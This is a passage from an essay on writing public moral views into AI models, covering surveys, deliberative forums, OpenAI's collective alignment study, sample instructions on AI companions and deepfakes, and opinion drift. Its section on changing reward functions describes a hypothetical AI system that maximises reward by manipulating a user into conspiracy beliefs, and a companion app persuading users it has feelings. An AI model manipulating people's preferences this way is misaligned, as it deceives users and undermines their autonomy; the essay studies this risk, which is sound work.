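Moral principles that people accepted long before 2022 often support conflicting answers to new questions about AI. An illustrator can say that nobody should profit from her work without her consent. The company that trained an image generator on it can reply that artists have always learned by studying other people's pictures without asking.

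People had already settled some conflicts between moral principles, such as the one between consent and political satire. They hadn't settled whether AI models may learn from artists' work without consent, because no art student could study millions of pictures and then sell imitations of all their styles within seconds. People's tolerance of art students imitating other artists may have depended on how slowly people learn. The developer can't tell from the principle alone whether it did, so the model should explain the disagreement to users without taking a side.

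The weights from Eriksson and colleagues' survey do not settle such conflicts, partly because they change with the setting. Dishonesty counted about twice as heavily against organisations' uses of AI as against personal uses, while benefit counted for much more in personal uses. The weights are also averages, which don't explain why the illustrator should give way.

### Who chooses the principles

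A developer could choose a moral principle to support almost any answer about whether people may delete an AI companion. The principle that people may dispose of what they own permits it, while the principle that they shouldn't abandon someone who depends on them might forbid it, if the companion counts as someone. A company that sells companions would have an interest in which principle its model applied.

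Even careful researchers influence a survey's results by choosing which qualities to list. Of the four principles this section began with, only honesty has a direct counterpart among the survey's five qualities. Participants couldn't tick "it is done without someone's consent" or "it causes suffering", which would be the natural objections to a sexual deepfake and to cruelty, respectively.

Pollsters make similar choices when they word a question, so relying on current opinion doesn't avoid the problem. A developer can reduce it by having people outside the company draw up several lists of principles before anyone works out the verdicts. If faked nudes are wrong under every reasonable list, the choice of list hardly matters. If the verdict on deletion changes from list to list, the developer should publish that result rather than pick the list it prefers.

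### What people may have learned since

The most serious objection is that people may understand AI better now than in 2021. Someone who believed then that AI companions could only deceive lonely people may since have met users who know they are talking to software and feel better for it. Holding that person to their earlier view would ignore what they learned.

The method can accommodate most learning of this kind because it holds the principles fixed but lets the facts change. For example, the objection to deceiving lonely people still stands. It no longer applies where users aren't deceived, but it still applies to an app that tells its users it missed them.

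Sometimes, though, people revise the principle itself. Many Americans who came to accept interracial marriage saw that they had been wrong about whom their principles of equality covered. New facts about marriage were not the main reason for the change. Fixing a model's principles as of 2021 therefore carries the same risk as fixing its opinions as of 2021, which is that the model will preserve a moral mistake, possibly one about machines.

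A developer should start from an older principle and depart from it when people can give a good reason that doesn't depend on what an AI model told them. The developer would still need to ask people what they think now and examine what influenced them, but could focus that work on questions where current opinion conflicts with the older principle.

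## Writing the views into a model and checking for feedback

Suppose a developer surveys the public and finds that 60% think it is wrong to delete an AI companion, and that most of them have reasons that don't come from a chatbot. The model could tell users that deletion is wrong, explain both sides, or decline to discuss the question. The survey doesn't show which of these the developer should choose, because it measures what people think about deletion, not what they want a model to say about it.

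### Five ways to turn views into behaviour

| Method | What the model does when a user asks about deletion | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | Says that deletion is wrong | Views that nearly everyone shares |
| Present the range of views | Explains why people on each side think as they do | Disputed questions that users want to think through |
| Follow informed deliberation | Gives the view people reach after hearing evidence and discussing it | Questions that few people have considered |
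| Follow rules from a fair procedure | Applies a rule that people chose by a process both sides could accept | Disputed questions on which the model has to act |
| Decline to take a side | Gives no verdict, but helps with practical matters | Disputed questions in which the developer has a stake |

Following the majority works when the majority is large and appears in every group, as it does for sexual deepfakes. It works badly when only 52% are on one side, because sampling error alone could reverse the model's answer after the next survey. Public support for companies steering AI also seems to depend on the goal. In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,800 people in Germany and 1,756 in the United States about adjusting what AI systems produce. Support was strongest for accuracy and safety. It was weaker for correcting bias and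 for having AI portray a better world, particularly in Germany. A company therefore has a weaker mandate for promoting a contested moral ideal than for getting the facts right.

To present the range of views, the model has to show the disagreement to each user. If a developer trained it to say "wrong" in 60% of conversations and "fine" in the other 40%, its answers would match a 60/40 split in public opinion, but no user would learn that people disagree. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that genuine conflicts of values should be visible to the people deliberating, which a varied set of answers doesn't guarantee. Showing the disagreement suits companionship and AI art, but not sexual deepfakes, where the model would have to present the 4% who would allow them as one side of a debate.

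A model that declines to take a side influences users less, which matters most when its developer profits from one of the answers. But users who want help thinking may find the model evasive, so a developer will often do better to have it give the arguments without a verdict.

Neither method works when a user asks the model to do something. The model can describe the dispute about AI art at length, but if a user asks for a picture in the style of a living illustrator, it has to either make the picture, which favours the user, or refuse, which favours the illustrator.

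### What people think after discussing it

Many people who answer a poll about AI companions are giving the first answer that comes to mind. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a representative sample, give the participants balanced briefing material, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey. A control group answers both surveys without joining the discussions:

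effect of deliberation = change among participants − change in the control group

Meta held a forum of this kind in October 2023 with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team. Participants discussed how chatbots should treat users, including how human the chatbots should be (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024). The forum had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States (Stanford CDDRL, *Science and Technology*).

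One proposal was that informed users should be free to use chatbots "in any way they like, including romantic relationships". In a session that Democracy Technologies observed, one participant called the idea creepy, then added that it might be a less harmful alternative to prostitution. A poll with a single question would have recorded only the first reaction. The Behavioural Insights Team reports that participants in Spain and Brazil strongly opposed such relationships.

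The share of the 393 American participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% before the forum to 54.4% afterwards, according to NBC News' *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI*. That is a net change of about 18 people, and only the part that exceeds the change in the control group can be attributed to the discussions.

People left Meta's forum thinking slightly better of AI. They may have learned something true, but Meta makes chatbots and gained from the change, which is a reason to examine the briefing material. A later forum, in November 2025, had more sponsors. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists Microsoft, PayPal and several other firms as partners in consulting 503 people in India and the United States, but companies that plan to use AI agents have much the same interest in the result. A developer would do better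 to pay an outside organisation to write the briefing material, and to publish it.

Such a forum can be fairly small. For an October 2025 poll on Colorado's AI law, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, plus control groups. Samples of this size are good for finding out which arguments change people's minds, but too small to measure a shift of a few percentage points.

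Informed opinion also differs from public opinion. If 60% of people oppose deletion but only 40% still do after a weekend of discussion, a model that follows the second figure will contradict what most of its users believe. The model should say that its position reflects the view of people who discussed the question at length, and give the reasons that persuaded them.

### Rules from a fair procedure

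Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the main task for theorists is to find fair principles for AI, which people with widely varying moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the true moral principles.

In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling argue that AI should be aligned with principles that come out of a fair process. They think two common alternatives, that AI should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless, leave too many cases undecided and don't take seriously the need to justify what an AI system does to the people it affects. For example, an image generator that only follows its users' intentions ignores the illustrator whose style it copies, while a fair process would give her a say.

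One candidate for such a process is the veil of ignorance, the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people should choose rules without knowing what position they will occupy. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested it in five studies with 2,508 participants. People behind the veil more often chose principles for AI that prioritised the worst-off, and more often stood by that choice on reflection. Greater attention to fairness explained the difference, while political orientation and attitudes to risk did not.

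This could work for AI art, where a participant might turn out to be the illustrator, the customer or an employee of the AI company. It can't settle questions about machine welfare, because the organisers would first have to decide whether a participant might turn out to be the AI, which is the question they want answered.

Großmann finds this approach more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but objects that it moves the problem to defining a fair process. He is right, though that problem may be easier. People who disagree about AI art may still agree that artists, customers and companies should all help write the rule. But a fair process doesn't remove AI influence, because participants bring what chatbots have told them about the facts.

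### OpenAI's public consultation

*Collective alignment* (2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to use the views of a varied group to change its own rules, the Model Spec. The study included over 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranking four possible answers to each and explaining the ranking. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec.

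People agreed with that model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure measures agreement with a model's reading of the Model Spec, which participants didn't have to read. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules, so some of the agreement may come from the model's ability to predict what people like. That would make the document look closer to public opinion than it is.

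OpenAI used two methods to find possible changes. In one, a researcher read the responses and proposed new wording, and a model judged whether participants' explanations supported it. In the other, a model looked for disagreements, proposed changes and tested which ones raised agreement. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that people would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But the first method wouldn't scale to a million people, because a researcher can't read that many explanations.

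One adopted change clarified the rule on political persuasion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces both versions. The old rule allowed "general" persuasive content that didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The new rule keeps that restriction and allows persuasive content for a broad or unspecified audience on any political topic, politician or party.

OpenAI did not adopt two proposals that had considerable support:

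- Many participants wanted the model to write more tailored political content. OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale targeting of individuals.
- A large share wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had already intended to allow this, but postponed it until it had done more research and built safeguards.

The refusal is easy to defend because participants judged each prompt in isolation, and someone who sees no harm in a single tailored message may not have considered how millions of them would affect an election. Still, as LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) points out, the company made the final decision. OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

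OpenAI created the prompts for the study instead of taking them from real conversations. Participants could rank only answers written by models. Their rankings are human opinions, but a developer that wants to learn about deleting AI companions should start with questions asked by people who have faced that decision.

### Collecting reasons as well as rankings

A ranking shows which answer someone prefers but not why. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of reasons from the same study. After ranking the answers to a prompt, participants rated possible criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add their own. The cleaned dataset contains 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. The researchers built the prompts around 12 of the Model Spec's rules, none of which specifically concerned AI companions or AI consciousness.

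The full version keeps criteria that contradict each other, while the core version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants. A developer writing a rule on a disputed question should use the full version, because the core version leaves out much of the disagreement that the model ought to describe.

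Two of the published examples suggest that what people want from a model depends on the question. For a user asking whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, participants wanted the model to give the arguments on both sides, and they rated taking a clear stance negatively. For a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and asks how to legally avoid hiring them, participants wanted the model to challenge the stereotype and warn about the law. These examples fit the idea that a model should take a position only where agreement is wide, but two examples can't establish a pattern.

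To score an answer with the full version, the researchers add up a contribution from each criterion it meets, then divide by the highest achievable score:

contribution = average rating × (number of raters)^¼

If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 6, it contributes 6 × 2 = 12. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated 10 contributes 10, almost as much. This protects unusual views, but it also gives a lot of weight to one person's pet concern.

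The researchers tested the scores on new answers to 140 of the prompts, with 982 participants. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking for about 75% of pairs, so they predict a group's preferences better than an individual's.

### A sample instruction on AI companions

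> When a user asks whether it is wrong to delete an AI companion, say that most experts see little or no evidence that any current chatbot is conscious, and that they disagree about future systems. Then give people's main reasons for and against deletion, without giving a verdict. Outside clearly fictional stories, never say or imply that you or the companion would suffer. If the user decides to delete it, explain how, and don't try to change their mind. Don't criticise an adult for having a companion. When a conversation becomes emotional, tell the user that you respond to emotional cues in their messages. If the user seems to be under 18, be kind, don't present yourself as a friend or partner, and encourage them to talk to people they trust.

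The instruction gives no verdict on deletion because there is no settled norm or good public survey on it, and because a company that sells AI companions gains if users think deletion is wrong. The model attributes the statement about consciousness to experts so that users know whose judgement it is.

The ban on the model claiming to suffer is the most important rule, because users who believe such claims will later repeat them in the developer's surveys. The exception for fiction lets the model help a novelist write a robot that fears death. A companion app could abuse this exception by labeling every conversation fiction, so the developer should test in particular whether the model claims to suffer when users say goodbye.

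The different treatment of adults and children follows the surveys, in which a majority accepted AI companions for lonely people and a larger majority wanted to discourage children from becoming attached to them. The line about emotional cues comes from a later Meta forum, whose participants wanted AI to tell people when it picks up on such cues and responds in human-like ways, according to Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*. Some users will find the notice cold, and repeating it in every message would be annoying, so once per conversation is enough.

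### A sample instruction on deepfakes

> Don't make or edit a picture, video or recording that shows a real, identifiable person undressed or in a sexual situation, even if the user promises to label it as fake or says the person agreed. Explain briefly that such a picture wrongs anyone who hasn't agreed to it, and that you can't check whether they have. Clearly label other realistic pictures of real people, and refuse if the user wants to pass them off as real. Help with obvious caricature and satire. If a user is the victim of a deepfake, explain how to save evidence, report the deepfake and ask for its removal.

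Here the instruction follows the majority, because opposition is overwhelming and the older principle of consent supports it. The instruction is stricter than that principle because it also has the model refuse requests from people who really do have consent. Those people lose a picture, but a model that accepted every claim of consent would not protect victims.

The second paragraph of the sample departs from the polls. In YouGov's survey, 59% would not allow AI tools to make realistic images of public figures, and a developer could reasonably ban them completely. The sample instead requires a label on non-sexual fakes, because the main objection to them is that they deceive people, and because people have long accepted satire of politicians.

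Both instructions contain reasons and concrete cases because short, abstract rules fail easily. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that vague written principles need constant repair when new situations arise. They also criticise training on preferences alone, which can't distinguish a value from an addiction or from social pressure. For example, a user who always prefers the reply that keeps the conversation going may love the companion or may be unable to stop. Edelman and colleagues favour more structured ways of representing values, but concede that these are still mostly theoretical.

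To build an instruction into a model, the developer can have the model answer many relevant prompts, score the answers against the instruction and train the model on the results. The developer should then test the model on prompts not used in training, including long conversations in which a user pleads for a different answer.

### How a model can change its own target

A released model may change the public views that its developer wrote into it. Micah Carroll and colleagues analyse this risk for a single user in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. A reward function is the formula that scores what an AI system does. Developers usually assume that a person's reward function stays the same, but Carroll and colleagues let it depend on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can alter.

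In their example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob doesn't want them, so the system loses 100 points for the first one. But that first one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system then gains 100 points for each one it shows him. If Bob's preferences at each moment determine the score, a system that plans at least three steps ahead gets the highest total by converting him. Bob ends up satisfied, so the system appears to be aligned with him. A companion app that maximised its users' approval over a year might similarly gain by first convincing them that AI companions have feelings.

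Using Bob's original preferences throughout isn't safe either. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him one. Retraining it from time to time might not help, because Bob would keep asking for more conspiracy theories.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose preferences count and find that each risks unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful. They expect their approach to extend to the changing values of a society. The table applies five of the eight to public opinion:

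| Preferences that count | What this would mean for public opinion | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Re-fit the model to every new survey | The system can gain by changing people |
| The person's at the start | Keep following the first survey | It can lock people into early views |
| The person's at the end | Ask people after years of use | Any influence they end up approving of counts as success |
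| Those the person would have had without the AI | Estimate opinion in a society without AI | Nobody can observe this, and it rules out learning from AI |
| All the person's possible preferences | Act only if early and late opinion both prefer the result to having no AI | Often only inaction qualifies |

The last method suits deepfakes because people with almost any view of AI would want a model to refuse to make sexual fakes of real people. For AI companions, it would often leave the model without an answer, which is another reason to withhold a verdict on deletion.

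### Drift that nobody intended

Bob's system changes him because doing so raises its score. Opinion can also drift if nothing in training rewards influence, as a simple model shows. Place average opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means that deleting a companion is perfectly acceptable. With each release, the public moves a fraction *a* of the way towards the model's position:

new opinion = old opinion + *a* × (model's position − old opinion)

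Suppose the developer re-fits the model to a new survey before every release, but the model ends up *b* points above public opinion each time. The lean might come from an unusual group of raters, machine-generated survey answers or the training text. Opinion then moves up by *a* × *b* with each release. With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 5, it moves half a point per release, or 5 points over ten releases. The drift continues until opinion reaches the end of the scale, although the model appears to be only 5 points off in each survey.

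Now suppose the developer fits the model once, with the same lean of 5 points, and never changes it. Opinion moves towards that fixed position, and the remaining gap shrinks by a tenth with each release:

| Releases | Shift if the developer re-fits each time | Shift if the target stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 10 | 5 points | 3.3 points |
| 20 | 10 points | 4.4 points |
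| 50 | 25 points | 5.0 points |

A fixed target limits the damage, but it also holds back changes in opinion that people have good reasons for. If new evidence pushes opinion by 1 point per release and the model pulls it back by a tenth of its distance from the target, opinion stops moving once it is 10 points away, however good the evidence is. With re-fitting, opinion would move by 1.5 points per release, and the model would cause a third of that movement.

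The value of *a* is the share of the public that the model reaches, multiplied by how far those people move towards the model's view. For example, *a* would be 0.1 if a third of the public each moved 30% of the way, which is probably too high for a single release. With *a* = 0.02, the drift is only 1 point in ten releases. The developer can reduce *b* by comparing the model's answers with a survey before each release, and *a* by having the model explain both sides without giving a verdict.

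### Checking for drift

The most basic check is to ask the public the same questions, in the same words, every year. Slow drift is hard to detect between consecutive surveys. Suppose each model release shifts the average answer by half a point, and answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. A pollster then needs about 40,000 people per survey to detect the shift from one release, but only about 400 to detect the 5-point shift from ten. The developer should therefore compare each survey with the first one as well as the previous one. Even if the answers have clearly changed, the developer can't tell why from the surveys alone, and the meaning of a word such as "companion" may change between surveys.

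To find the cause, the developer can randomly assign volunteers to versions of the model with different stances and survey their views before, after and some months later. This also gives an estimate of *a*. If two versions are 10 points apart and their users end up 1 point apart, *a* is 0.1 among users. Detecting a 1-point difference takes about 10,000 people per group, though surveying everyone beforehand reduces that number. With the same *a*, versions 40 points apart would produce a 4-point difference, which about 625 people per group would be enough to detect.

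The more extreme versions are also harder to justify, since the developer would be deliberately pushing people's moral views. The developer should tell volunteers that they may get a model with a slant, explain afterwards which one they had, and exclude children. The warning may put people on their guard and make the effect look smaller than it is in ordinary use. Excluding people who are very attached to an AI companion would protect them, but the trial would then miss the people a companion is most likely to influence.

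The developer should also keep the earliest answers unchanged, with their exact wording, dates and records of exposure, and never train on them. An outside archive could hold a copy so that the company can't quietly revise its baseline. The answers should serve only as a record for comparison, because treating them as a permanent target would bring back the problem of the fixed model. Privacy limits how much the archive can hold. Someone who described a relationship with a chatbot in 2026 may later ask for the description to be erased, and the developer should do so even though it leaves a gap in the record.

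Finally, the developer should decide in advance how much drift will trigger a review, because a company that sees the results first can find a reason to call them harmless. The threshold has to allow for chance. Two surveys of 1,000 people, with the same standard deviation, will differ by 2 points or more about 7% of the time even when opinion hasn't changed. With 20 questions, a 2-point threshold would therefore give one or two false alarms per survey. A 4-point threshold would almost never give a false alarm, but in the example it would let opinion drift for about eight releases before triggering a review.

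A review shouldn't automatically reverse the change, since people may have changed their minds for good reasons. It should look at the trial results, the news and the reasons people give before deciding whether to alter the model. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* suggests who should do this by comparing AI systems to unelected officials, whose decisions people can accept if democratic bodies oversee them and they give reasons others can challenge. A developer can publish its reasons and let outsiders contest them, but it can't provide its own democratic oversight.
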